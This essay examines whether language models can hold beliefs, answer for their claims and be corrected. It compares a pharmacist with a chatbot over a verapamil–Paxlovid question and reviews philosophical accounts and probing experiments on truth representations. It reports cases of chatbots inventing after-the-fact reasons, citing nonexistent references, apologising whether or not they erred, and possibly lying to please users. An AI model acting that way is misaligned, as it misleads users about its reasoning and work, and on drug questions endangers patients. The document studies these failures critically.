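# Can AI systems hold beliefs, answer for what they say, and be shown to be wrong?

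## What does it mean to be shown to be mistaken?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text in reply to text, and companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build chatbots on top of them. Some of what chatbots produce is false. People say false things too, and have long dealt with this by challenging each other. Somebody objects, and the speaker defends the claim with reasons or can't. A speaker who turns out to be wrong admits it and does better next time, or loses some of other people's trust. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this practice can work on a language model. They disagree about whether a model takes anything to be true, whether it makes sense to blame a model or demand that it put things right, and how much correcting a model changes it.

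### A pharmacist and a chatbot

Two people who take verapamil, a medicine for high blood pressure, are prescribed Paxlovid, an antiviral for COVID-19. One asks a pharmacist whether the drugs are safe together, and the other asks a chatbot. Both get the answer yes, which is false because the combination can lower blood pressure too far.

The chatbot's part of the story is based on a real case. According to *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients*, a release from the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP), researchers put this question to ChatGPT in 2023, and the answer was that there were no reports of an interaction. Newer models may well do better on this pair of drugs, but their reliability on drug interactions is still in doubt. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review of August 2026, calls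 their outputs "highly inconsistent" for unsupervised use in high-stakes decisions. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT-5 with a standard interaction checker on intensive-care patients because they regarded the question as open.

In the pharmacist's case, the customer gets dizzy, a doctor traces it to the pair of medicines, and the customer returns to the counter and says, "You told me these were safe." The pharmacist can't dismiss the complaint, because she did say so. If the customer asks why she thought so, she might reply that she checked the pair in the pharmacy's software and misread the result, or that she relied on memory. Other people can check either answer against the software's log. It matters which is true, because a habit of misreading results needs a different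 correction from a habit of relying on memory.

She then has to admit the mistake, an obligation that health professions call the duty of candour. In Britain, the General Pharmaceutical Council's guidance on this duty, *Keeping patients safe* (2022), requires her to tell the patient that something went wrong, apologise, offer a remedy if one exists, and explain the short- and long-term effects. It also expects her to reflect and to think about how to prevent a repeat. She might stop answering questions about drug interactions from memory, for example.

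Her reputation also changes. The customer may go elsewhere, and colleagues may start double-checking her. A serious concern can lead to an investigation of her fitness to practise. A committee may count an apology as evidence of insight and will take a deliberate cover-up very seriously. Trust can also recover. In the General Pharmaceutical Council's *New GPhC resources on duty of candour highlight importance of openness*, Sarah Seddon, a pharmacist who speaks for patients, says part of the point of candour is to look after the patient well enough "to restore their trust".

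### How a language model produces an answer

To work out what the other customer can do, we need to know a little about how a language model produces answers. A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units with a number, called a weight, attached to each connection between them. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the task that gives these models their name, which is to compute how probable each possible next token is, given some text. A token is a word or a piece of one. After "To be or not to", the token "be" gets a high probability. The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer is complete. The pick often involves some chance, so two people who type the same question about verapamil can receive opposite answers from the same model.

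In pretraining, developers run the network over text that often totals trillions of words, and adjust its weights so that it predicts the next token better. The resulting model continues text well but follows instructions badly. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example conversations and human rankings of competing answers. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. The assistant's politeness is therefore not a separate layer that could be removed to reveal a neutral model.

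Once the chatbot is in service, its weights normally stay fixed, and nothing a customer types changes them. Within a conversation, the model works from the text so far, called its context, which acts as a working memory of limited length. Each running conversation is a separate instance, and many instances can use the same weights at once without access to one another.

Some products store information outside the network, such as notes about the user, and copy it into the context of later conversations. Others connect the model to tools, such as a search engine or a drug-interaction database, and add the results to the context. Tools can make a large difference. Lin cites a system with access to genetics databases that scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, compared with 0.00 to 0.44 for models without tools. Companies may also use logs of conversations to train a later model.

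None of this settles whether a model believes or understands anything. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is inferring that because developers trained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. A training objective explains what shaped the network, but not how the network meets that objective. Lin, who thinks current models lack unified beliefs, makes much the same complaint about the phrase "just autocomplete".

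### The same steps at the keyboard

The second customer can issue a challenge. Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, searched a large public collection of real chatbot conversations and found 24 in which users pursued a recognisable error over several turns. The users supplied contrary facts, quizzed the system on things they already knew, asked whether it had made the answer up, or complained.

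Chatbots readily produce text that looks like a reason, and here the parallel with the pharmacist begins to weaken. One of Erdal's users wanted a link to a laptop maker's support page and kept getting wrong ones. ChatGPT eventually explained that the link might have changed since it last checked, though it had never checked anything. Erdal calls this performative accountability: the reply mirrors the user's demand for an account, but the model has no memory of why it produced the earlier answer. Magnus, Buccella and D’Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, give a similar case. A chatbot refused to link to its sources, citing copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse them. When the user objected that this made no sense, it withdrew both reasons and blamed its training data and instructions instead. References alone are not more reliable. In the study that ASHP reported, only eight of ChatGPT's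 answers included references, and all eight included works that do not exist. These are old cases with older models, and it would take experiments, rather than a handful of transcripts, to show how often a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer.

It is easy to get a chatbot to admit a mistake. In October 2024 a user told Microsoft Copilot that an answer from a few days earlier had cost them $130. Copilot apologised warmly and asked what the topic had been. Magnus and colleagues use cases like this to argue that chatbots apologise because a user has expressed a grievance, whether or not it has any grounds. If so, the apology isn't evidence that the answer was wrong, since a user who complained about a correct answer would have got one too. They allow that a future chatbot might decline to apologise when it had been right, and apologise more profusely for graver errors, so that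 users could learn something from its apologies. They still wouldn't regard these as genuine apologies, because they think a genuine apology needs an agent that can take responsibility.

A correction may change the system's practice for the rest of the conversation, because it stays in the context. The next customer's conversation starts from the same weights without it. A stored memory could carry a note about verapamil into this customer's future chats, but ordinarily not into anyone else's. For a lasting change for everybody, the company has to retrain the model, change its standing instructions or connect it to a better source. Such a change reaches every user at once, which the pharmacist cannot achieve.

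Reputation is hard to apply to a chatbot for a different reason. The pharmacist keeps her name and registration when she changes jobs. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the brand name or the customer noticing, and the same model can run under several brands. Customers can trust "the chatbot" less, but it's not obvious what exactly they should distrust, or whether that should include next month's version.

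### Five conditions, and the difference between an error and a mistake

Call a mistake socially legible when other people can recognise it, trace it to a speaker, and see the speaker acknowledge and correct it. The pharmacist's case suggests five conditions for this:

1. The claim belongs to a speaker, who put it forward as true and can't disown it as someone else's words.
2. Others can test the claim against reasons, meaning both the evidence about the drugs and the speaker's own grounds for the answer.
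3. The speaker acknowledges the failure, and would not have done so if the claim had been right.
4. The speaker's later conduct changes in a way that makes the same failure less likely.
5. Others can adjust their trust in that speaker, downwards after a failure and upwards after a repair.

People often fall short of these conditions, which describe when the whole routine works, but it can still work partly. A pharmacist who denies a mistake is still mistaken, and her customers can still find out. The same person doesn't have to meet all the conditions, either. The General Pharmaceutical Council does not expect pharmacists to take personal responsibility for a system failure or a colleague's mistake. But the patient still has a right to an apology from the most appropriate member of the team, and the pharmacy's owner has to maintain an environment in which staff report errors and learn from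 them.

The ownership condition depends on a distinction between errors and mistakes, which everyday English treats as the same thing. An error is a false output, whoever or whatever produced it. A mistake is an error that belongs to someone, because they believed the claim or committed themselves to it. A misprint in a drug leaflet is an error, and the typesetter may have made a mistake, but the leaflet hasn't. Committing to a claim can be enough to make an error someone's mistake, even if they didn't believe it. If the pharmacist said yes absent-mindedly, with no view about verapamil, the mistake is still hers, because a customer may reasonably take a pharmacist's yes as her word. If she had said "the computer has them down as fine", she would have committed herself to less.

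The chatbot's answer was plainly an error. But it was a mistake only if the model believed the claim or somebody (the model, the company, or the person who deployed it) stood behind it. Possibly nobody did. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Gene Flenady call this situation a "testimony gap".

A false sentence on a screen also doesn't show whether anything inside the model was wrong. Millière and Buckner explain that an internal state represents something only if it can be incorrect. Their example is a neural state in a frog that is usually caused by flies but occasionally by bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents flies-or-bees and can never be wrong. It misrepresents the bee only if its function is to detect flies. The chatbot's network might contain a state that represents the two drugs as compatible, a state that represents them as dangerous even though the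 text says otherwise, or neither.

### The sceptical argument

Some critics think the chatbot's problem goes much deeper than hollow apologies. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) divide human judgement into seven stages, from perception to weighing values. They compare each stage with what they take to be its counterpart in a language model, and find that the two diverge every time. On their account, a model has no mechanism for forming, holding or revising beliefs, and "no internal locus where claims can be tested, withdrawn, or defended". They also hold that its errors have no consequences for it, and that when asked to defend a judgement, it can only generate more plausible text.

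They call the resulting condition epistemia, in which plausible wording takes the place of evaluation and readers feel they know something without having judged it. Better accuracy would not solve this, because a chatbot that was right about verapamil would be open to the same complaint.

Quattrociocchi repeats the case for general readers in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, and describes an experiment in which 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources and justified their ratings. The models' ratings often resembled the human ones, but their justifications drew on patterns of language, while the people appealed to outside facts and past events. This is evidence about how models justify a rating, and it bears only indirectly on whether they hold anything to be true.

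With a step added that usually goes unstated, the argument is:

1. A language model has no beliefs.
2. A language model is not accountable: nobody can properly blame it, sanction it or hold it to a duty of repair.
3. A language model does not lastingly correct itself.
4. Asking for reasons, accepting admissions and giving or withdrawing trust work only on speakers that have beliefs, are accountable and can lastingly correct themselves.
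5. So these ordinary ways of assessing speakers fail on language models.

Testing the claim about belief requires first asking what it takes to believe something, which philosophical theories disagree about. The next question is whether experiments find anything in models that fits. The claim about accountability depends on whether a model can answer for what it says and, if it can't, who does. The claim about self-correction is the most straightforwardly empirical. It depends on whether models revise wrong answers for good reasons and whether the revisions last. The unstated step, number 4, depends on whether a model could have good reasons for an output without believing it, and whether trust, as opposed to the mere reliance people place on a bathroom scale, requires the trusted thing to have beliefs.

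The argument depends heavily on its fourth step. If the ordinary practices require belief, accountability and lasting correction together, the sceptic has to establish only one of the first three premises, so an opponent has to refute all three. If each practice requires only some of these properties, the conclusion may hold for some practices and not others. For example, it might make sense to ask a model for reasons but not to accept its apology. Small children show that someone can have one of these properties without another, since they believe many things but are accountable for very little.

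*Beyond Epistemia* (2026), a reply to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, objects that they consider humans within their whole biological, social and institutional setting but consider only the machine's text-generating core, so much of the contrast they report comes from their premises. The same objection applies to the pharmacist example. She had software with a log, colleagues and a regulator, so it may be fairer to compare her with the chatbot together with its tools, its stored memory and the company that retrains it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues doubt that such additions help, because they think retrieval, tools and external memory make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing".

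## What would it take for a language model to believe something?

Suppose the pharmacist believed that verapamil and Paxlovid were safe together. Philosophers have three main accounts of what made this true. Representationalists say she had a state in her head that stood for the claim and played the right part in causing what she said and did. Dispositionalists say her belief consisted in tendencies to act and react in certain ways, such as saying yes if someone asked, handing over the box without a warning, and being surprised to hear about a dizzy customer. Interpretationists say she believed it because attributing that belief to her, along with her other beliefs and wishes, makes the best sense of her behaviour.

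The three accounts rarely conflict when applied to people, but a language model might satisfy one and fail another. The sceptic's premise that models have no beliefs could therefore be true on one account and false on another.

Decision theory also uses "belief" in a much thinner sense, in which a belief can be just a probability distribution. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical blog post by Jessica from January 2026, describes a speaker who uses "beliefs" in this sense when discussing language models. She never gets to present her results because the audience objects to the word and then to every substitute she offers. In this thin sense, a model has beliefs almost by definition, but they are about the next token. A high probability for "yes" after a question about verapamil isn't yet a degree of belief that the drugs are safe.

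### Judging by behaviour

Interpretationists, most famously Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, think that to have beliefs is to behave in complex ways that are best explained by beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that, on this view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. The system's internal workings aren't directly relevant. Because the view defines beliefs in terms of goals, it implies that a chatbot whose actions promote no goal has no beliefs, however much information it stores.

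People already attribute beliefs to simple devices. Murray Shanahan's article *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a phone that "thinks we are in the car park". Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and with a phone it is harmless shorthand. A system counts as a believer only if its behaviour is rich enough that attributing beliefs to it helps explain what it does.

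Goldstein and Levinstein don't think that producing only text is a serious obstacle to a chatbot having beliefs. Some models control robot arms, and Google's PaLM-E can pick out a bag of potato chips from a counter on request. Text is probably enough anyway, because we would credit beliefs to a person who could act only by writing. In experimental games about dividing money, GPT-4 tended to ask for a smaller share as the responder if it had previously played the proposer. Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and other tools, can do much more. They break a job into subgoals, run tests, and change the plan when a test fails. If such an agent opens a particular file, a natural explanation is that it believed the bug was there.

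Goldstein and Levinstein still hesitate to say that agents have beliefs, for three reasons. Users set the agent's goals, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and training may have left the agent with competing tendencies instead of one ordered set of aims. The first reason seems weak to me as a general test, since an employer sets many of a pharmacist's goals and she still has beliefs. The second is weaker for products that carry notes from one session to the next.

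The patchwork is harder to dismiss. It is closely related to instability, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. A small change in the wording of a question can produce a very different answer, which makes it hard to see the answers as different means to one goal.

Goldstein and Levinstein sketch two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so a session about chess and a session about poetry needn't agree. Alternatively, there might be one stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and the shifting answers would then be evidence of lying. In that case, the chatbot that said yes about verapamil might have told an untruth without being mistaken about the drugs. But the lying reply could explain away any inconsistency, so whoever offers it needs separate evidence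 of what the model takes to be true. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question about action open, and want researchers to test how well a model's strategies in games hold up when the prompt changes.

Dispositionalists also look at patterns of behaviour, but they can spell out the pattern for one claim at a time. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, argues that whether someone believes a claim depends entirely on surface facts. These include how the person would behave, what they would consciously experience and what they would go on to think, but not their neural wiring. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be inclined to say so, refuse to wear them, feel revolted by them, and think a little less of a friend's taste for wearing them. He compares this to being an extravert. Some arrangement of the brain makes a person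 extraverted, but being an extravert consists of acting, feeling and thinking as extraverts do.

Schwitzgebel uses an example to argue that an account of belief should leave out inner architecture. Two friends, Trina and Jordan, act, feel and reason alike about dungarees, although Jordan's inner architecture is different. We could say that Trina believes dungarees are hideous and Jordan "schmelieves" it, but we would then want a third word for what they have in common. We would use that word nearly all the time, because what they have in common is enough for everyday purposes such as choosing a birthday present. He suggests that it is also what we meant, or should have meant, by "belief" all along. Critics reply that a scientific account of belief should describe the underlying architecture. He thinks that would give us a science of human belief, or mammal belief, and would exclude aliens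 and machines without examining them.

Conscious experience is part of Schwitzgebel's pattern, so a system without any could be at best an in-between case of a believer. He expects no agreement soon about whether machines are conscious. He therefore defines a substitute, belief*, which leaves consciousness out. A language model believes* a claim P if:

1. when someone asks it directly about P, it consistently produces P or text that fits with P;
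2. it frequently does the same when P is relevant to something else it is writing;
3. it rarely denies P, professes ignorance about P, or denies what plainly follows from P and its other beliefs*;
4. when P and its other beliefs* plainly imply some further claim Q, and Q matters to what it is about to write, it commonly writes Q or enters a state that makes Q easier to produce later;
5. all this is relatively stable unless new evidence against P turns up.

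A chatbot would fail the first condition if it told one customer yes and another no because it picks tokens partly at random. A chatbot would have trouble meeting the second and fourth if it always said yes to the direct question but left Paxlovid out of every treatment plan it drew up for someone on verapamil.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel judged that the models of the day did not, in general, meet the conditions. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed manganese as 25, iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and finally said cobalt. Models have improved a lot since then, so I wouldn't put much weight on the example. His more lasting point is that a model can meet the conditions for some claims and not others. He thought the same generation of models did well enough on common knowledge, such as Paris being the capital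 of France, and he sees no sharp line between a model's beliefs* and its inconsistent answers. People are inconsistent too, so the standard of consistency can't be very high.

He also expects the asterisk to disappear from ordinary speech. Suppose somebody moves a patient's pills while a nursing robot is out of the room. The robot goes back to the drawer where they had been and asks whether anyone has moved them. Most people would say the robot thought the pills were still there, and they'd be describing a false belief.

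### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in a model. Researchers can pay people to report their beliefs honestly. Under one payment rule, based on the Brier score, a person announces a probability x for a claim and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Someone whose real degree of belief is 0.9 can expect to earn 91 cents by announcing 0.9, but only 90 cents by announcing 1. A language model can't collect the money, and it's unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

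With models, though, researchers have the advantage of complete access to the inside. They can read the network's activations, the temporary pattern of activity that a piece of text sets off in it, and alter them to see how the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, some way the network marks a claim as true or false (or as more or less likely) and uses the mark to work out what to write. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations alone. A probe will often find something, and Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, all matters of degree, for deciding whether what it finds is belief-like.

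Accuracy means that the probe's readings should be mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. We credit a model with beliefs partly to explain why it performs so well, and true beliefs would help explain that. Davidson similarly held that someone interpreting an unknown language has to start by supposing that its speakers are mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. But testers have to use settled facts, most of which are also widely believed and easy to check online, and a probe might be picking up either of those properties instead of truth. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann found that some very accurate probes failed once the test sentences included the word "not".

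Coherence means that the readings should fit together. If the model gives a claim a probability of 0.8, it should give the denial 0.2. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and the method should also work on compound sentences. Nobody needs to know the right answers to check for coherence. The number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so the probabilities of the two should add up to 1, whichever is true. But coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. A full description of a world in which Paris is in Italy could be coherent, and a probe that tracked truth in that world would pass.

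Uniformity means that a network represents truth in the same way across different subjects. Researchers could then train a probe on cities and numbers, where they know the answers, and use it on questions where they don't. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include this criterion partly for researchers' convenience. A network that represented truth in one way for cities and another for medicines would still have beliefs in some sense, but it wouldn't have a single representation of them. Uniformity also wouldn't prove much by itself, because a network could represent whether a sentence is in French in the same way on every topic.

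The last criterion is use, meaning that the network has to draw on the representation, in a role that suits a belief, when it produces text. For example, a prompt might ask whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If a researcher shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity and the answer changes from the umbrella to the newspaper, that would be some evidence of use. Yet networks use plenty of representations that aren't beliefs. If a researcher edits the representation of "people" from plural to singular, "is" should become a likelier next word than "are", though the edit has nothing to do with truth. It is also hard to know what effect to look for, because a belief's effects depend on goals, since true beliefs help both honest speakers and liars, who use them to say opposite things.

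A state that met all four criteria would be much better evidence of belief than a state that met only one, but I don't think it would be conclusive. A state that marks claims most people would accept could also be accurate on settled facts, roughly coherent, uniform and in constant use. To distinguish it from a state that marks true claims, testers would need claims that most people are wrong about but that the model has had the chance to learn the truth about.

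False beliefs matter even more for deciding whether models make mistakes. Herrmann and Levinstein start with true beliefs because these are easier to find, and hope to extend the method to subjects where a model is systematically wrong. A reliable method would let a researcher check whether the network that answered yes about verapamil had represented the combination as safe, or had represented it as dangerous and still answered yes. Herrmann and Levinstein take no position on whether any existing model meets the criteria. If none does, they don't think it would be very useful to describe models as having beliefs.

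Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident about a weaker claim, that models have internal states that represent the world at all. They collect five conditions from different philosophical theories of representation. The states should carry information about the world, help cause the output, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, and mirror the structure of what they represent. They should also come from a process of selection that gives them a function, as evolution does for a toad's fly-detecting states.

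Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. The training data were lists such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or any description of a board. Probes could still read from the activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But the probes might have computed the board from a record of the moves, so the researchers edited the activations to change the state of the board. The model's predictions changed as they would if the network was using that board to choose its moves.

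There is also evidence for the other conditions. After seeing a few examples of "north" and "east" in a grid of numbers, GPT-3 could correctly label "south" and "west", which suggests that its internal states for directions are related to one another in the right way. Researchers who traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it combined separately stored facts to answer a question, and that it activated rhyming words before writing the line that led up to them. Training selects weights that reduce prediction error, much as evolution selects useful traits. Goldstein and Levinstein don't see why it should matter that mutations are random and the adjustments in training aren't.

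Some results suggest the opposite. Othello-GPT may rely on thousands of one-off rules to choose a move, and models that have learned "A is B" sometimes fail on "B is A". Goldstein and Levinstein think such cases suggest that the representations exist but are complicated and sensitive to context. Even if they are right, representing a board falls short of believing that a piece is on F5. Most representationalist theories also require a belief to combine with desires to produce action. A representation that steers the output under one prompt but not another is doubtful as a belief in this sense, so instability is a problem for these theories too. Goldstein and Levinstein still expect representationalists to get an answer sooner than interpretationists, because researchers can examine everything inside a model.

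### Contact with the world

Shanahan argues in *Talking about Large Language Models* that nothing counts as a belief about our shared world unless its holder has a general ability to update beliefs on evidence from that world. A person who says that Burundi is south of Rwanda can look it up, ask someone who knows, or argue about it, and then change his mind. The bare model, meaning the network without the systems that companies build around it, can do none of this. The likelihood of "Burundi" as the next word is only a fact about words, like the likelihood of "little" after "twinkle, twinkle".

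Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, denies that he meant, as many readers thought, that a model is just a token predictor and therefore can't have beliefs. Following Wittgenstein, he asks how we should use the word "belief" and makes no claim about what belief ultimately is. He thinks the word originally belongs to creatures that find things out and act on what they learn. A person who is asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over, look in and report back, but a simple chatbot can't. The word needs fewer caveats as designers add images, web search and the ability to run code, and fewer still when they put the model in control of a robot.

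He questions how much some additions to a language model achieve. A model that outputs "dog" for a photograph may be responding to the kennel rather than the dog. A robot that fetches a sponge may still have learned all its language from text, without sharing a world with other speakers. When a system can consult outside sources, he says only that the word "belief" becomes "a little less misleading".

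His firmest denial therefore applies to a component that hardly anyone uses alone. If a chatbot says yes about verapamil, then looks the pair up in an interaction database, finds a warning and withdraws the answer, it has done roughly what Bob does when he looks up Burundi. Chatbots may not do this reliably, but lack of access to anything outside the conversation is no longer the obstacle to belief.

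Goldstein and Levinstein respond to a related worry that the states of a text-only system can't be about the world. They point out that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the network, so a causal chain runs from cats to the network's activations. Direct causation may not even be necessary. A barometer reading represents a coming storm although the storm doesn't cause the reading, since falling air pressure causes both. This persuades me that a network's states can represent the world. It doesn't answer Shanahan's objection, because a state can be about cats even if the system has no way to discover that it is wrong about them.

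A better reply to Shanahan is that even a plain chatbot receives one kind of evidence, which is what the user types. People also get much of what they believe about medicines from reading and being told, and the pharmacist has probably never watched these two drugs interact. Shanahan could accept that, because he requires a general ability to check claims against the world, and the pharmacist has that ability even where she hasn't used it.

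### Can a description of the sampling process rule out belief?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further than Shanahan, and part of their case is a mathematical picture of text generation. Tokens are points, joined by arrows weighted by the probability that the model gives to each next token in a given context. An answer is a random walk along these arrows. Developers can adjust the randomness, but no setting directs the walk toward the truth. True and false continuations are drawn from the same distribution. The walk tends to stay in regions that correspond to common phrases and familiar ideas, which an observer might mistake for conviction. On this view, the walk stops without the model having concluded anything.

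This describes sampling accurately but leaves out how the network arrives at P(w | c). The probabilities depend on the entire context, and the number of possible contexts grows very quickly with length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion contexts of two tokens and 125 trillion of three. No network could store a separate set of probabilities for every possible conversation, so it has to compute them. The computation might use loose associations between words, or a state that marks the two drugs as dangerous together. Both could produce exactly the same random walk, so we can't tell from the walk which one the network uses.

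An observer with enough data could also draw the pharmacist's conversation as a random walk, because at any point in a sentence there is some probability that she will say each possible next word. Nobody would conclude from this that she had no view about verapamil. Othello-GPT can also be described truthfully at two levels. Its games are random walks over moves, and a representation of the board helps to determine the probabilities at each step.

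Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that representing a board position is very different from representing truth. Even Goldstein and Levinstein observe that the rules of Othello are like a grammar in that they permit some moves and forbid others, so the model may only have learned an unusual language. That seems fair, and the example doesn't establish that chatbots have beliefs. It still shows that we can't infer what is inside a network from the fact that its output is a random walk. Perhaps nothing in a chatbot distinguishes true continuations from false ones, but researchers have to examine its internal states to support that claim.

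The argument that training rewards plausible text and not truth has a similar gap, and it commits the redescription fallacy again. Herrmann and Levinstein compare training with evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for reproducing, although humans came to track the truth in some areas. The comparison shows only that language models could do the same.

Their objection about goals seems stronger to me than the one about the random walk. They say that models have no goals of their own and that post-training only makes them behave as if they had preferences. If nothing can have beliefs without also having desires, a system without goals has no beliefs. An interpretationist would answer that having preferences is just behaving as if one had them, consistently and in enough detail. The disagreement is then about how well goals explain what coding agents do.

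### Who would the believer be?

Anyone who thinks a language model has beliefs also has to say what exactly holds them. Suppose two customers ask the same model the same question about verapamil and get opposite answers. If the believer is the network with its fixed weights, it gave both answers and seems to have no settled view. If each running conversation, or instance, is a separate believer, there are two believers and one is mistaken.

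Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session involves a separate agent, which favours attributing beliefs to the instance rather than to the fixed network. So does an argument about revising beliefs. The philosopher Grace Helton holds that you believe something only if you would be obliged to give it up when faced with strong counter-evidence, and that you can't be obliged to do something you are unable to do. Nothing a user types changes the weights, so by this standard the fixed network has no beliefs. An instance may meet the standard, because a correction stays in its context and can change what it writes afterwards. Goldstein and Levinstein compare what the weights store to beliefs people hold without thinking about them, and activations to beliefs people currently have in mind. A model might have only the second kind. It would lose everything it learned in a conversation when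 the conversation ended, but people forget things too, though less completely.

Treating the instance as the believer has a drawback. Vast numbers of instances run on the same weights, which is why they agree that Paris is the capital of France. It would be odd to explain this agreement as a coincidence among separate believers.

Another candidate for the believer is the persona, the character that a model produces in text. If a user asks a chatbot to play a flat-earther, it replies as one, but few people would conclude that the network thinks the earth is flat. The helpful assistant that answers by default may also be a character. Shanahan has suggested that people can use words such as "believes" more freely about chatbots if they regard their behavior as role play. The assistant would then believe that the drugs are safe in the way that a character in a play believes something.

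Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria could help to decide between these candidates. Suppose a probe found a representation of truth that met all four. If the network still represented "the earth is flat" as false while the character asserted it, that would be a reason to look for a believer other than the character. If the representation changed whenever the character did, the character would be the more plausible believer. If what matters is the ability to look things up, as it does for Shanahan, the believer might be the whole product, including its search engine and databases, and changing a database could change its beliefs.

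Whether the believer is the instance or the network matters to a customer who comes back to complain. If it is the instance, a customer who returns to the same conversation can show it that it was wrong, and any admission would at least be about a claim it made itself. The next customer's instance has no mistake to admit, although it is just as likely to make one. If the believer is the network, the same believer that apologised to the first customer may then tell the second that the drugs are safe.

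## What do experiments find when they look for beliefs?

Some researchers look for beliefs in a model's internal activity, and others look for them in its choices. The work on internal activity is older. Its early results were impressive but turned out to be fragile, and understanding what went wrong makes the newer experiments easier to judge.

### Training a probe for truth

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network represents "Tripoli is a city in Libya" as true. The network processes text in stages called layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for every token. The researcher gathers thousands of sentences, labels them true or false, runs them through the model, and saves the list for the last word of each sentence at one layer. She picks the last word because information in these networks flows only from earlier words to later ones, so only the numbers for "Libya"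 can reflect the whole sentence. She then trains a probe, which takes only a saved list as input and turns it into a single number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe until sentences labelled true come out near 1 and the others near 0.

To find out whether a probe has learned anything general, researchers test it on a subject left out of its training. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used about 6,000 statements on six subjects, including cities, companies and scientific facts, training on five subjects and testing on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the procedure on LLaMA 30B, a model from Meta, and also got good scores. At the network's last layer, their probes correctly classified 83% of the statements about science and 72% of the statements about companies as true or false.

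Levinstein and Herrmann then added "not" to the sentences. "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and a probe that detected truth should have changed its output from true to false. On the negated facts, accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than chance. They then trained new probes on the original versions of the test sentences, together with 550 negated statements about companies, but accuracy rose only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned some property that matches truth in simple positive sentences but not elsewhere.

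The labels are part of the difficulty, because researchers can only label sentences whose truth is settled. Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that does without labels. It pairs each sentence with its negation and trains a probe to give the two sentences numbers, p and q, that add up to about 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial should. A probe could manage that by answering 0.5 every time, so the method also penalises it for hedging. The penalty for each pair is:

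(1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)²

A probe that detects only the word "not" could output 1 for every sentence without it and 0 for every sentence with it. Its penalty would be zero, although it would have no information about truth. Most of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes learned roughly this. At the last layer they gave plain sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones an average of 0.04, and overall accuracy was between 50% and 57%. Burns and colleagues' method of rescaling the numbers to hide the grammatical cue didn't work on these sentences.

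A better rescaling might fix that, but Levinstein and Herrmann have a more general worry. The probability that a claim is true and commonly believed, and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also add up to 1. The same holds for endless other combinations, so a method that checks only whether probabilities add up to 1 can't pick out truth. The penalty also distorts degrees of belief. It is 0.16 for an answer of 0.6 and 0.4 but almost zero for 0.99 and 0.01, so training pushes the probe towards certainty however unsure the model may be.

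### Better probes, and a test of all four criteria

Friedman and Duede (2026) review later studies in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. Several groups found that larger models do separate true sentences from false ones along a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of the numbers in the list, and that the same direction works across different sets of sentences. Bürger and colleagues concluded that there are two such directions, one that marks truth in general and one that also depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. That would explain the earlier failures, since a probe trained only on affirmative sentences can't distinguish the two.

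The choice of layer may matter too. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a probe that sorted clear truths and falsehoods with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. In later layers the information was either gone or harder to separate. Levinstein and Herrmann looked at layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer network, which may have been too late. The overview concludes that models sometimes give wrong answers that they are able to identify as wrong. The 94% accuracy still doesn't show whether the probe detects truth or common belief.

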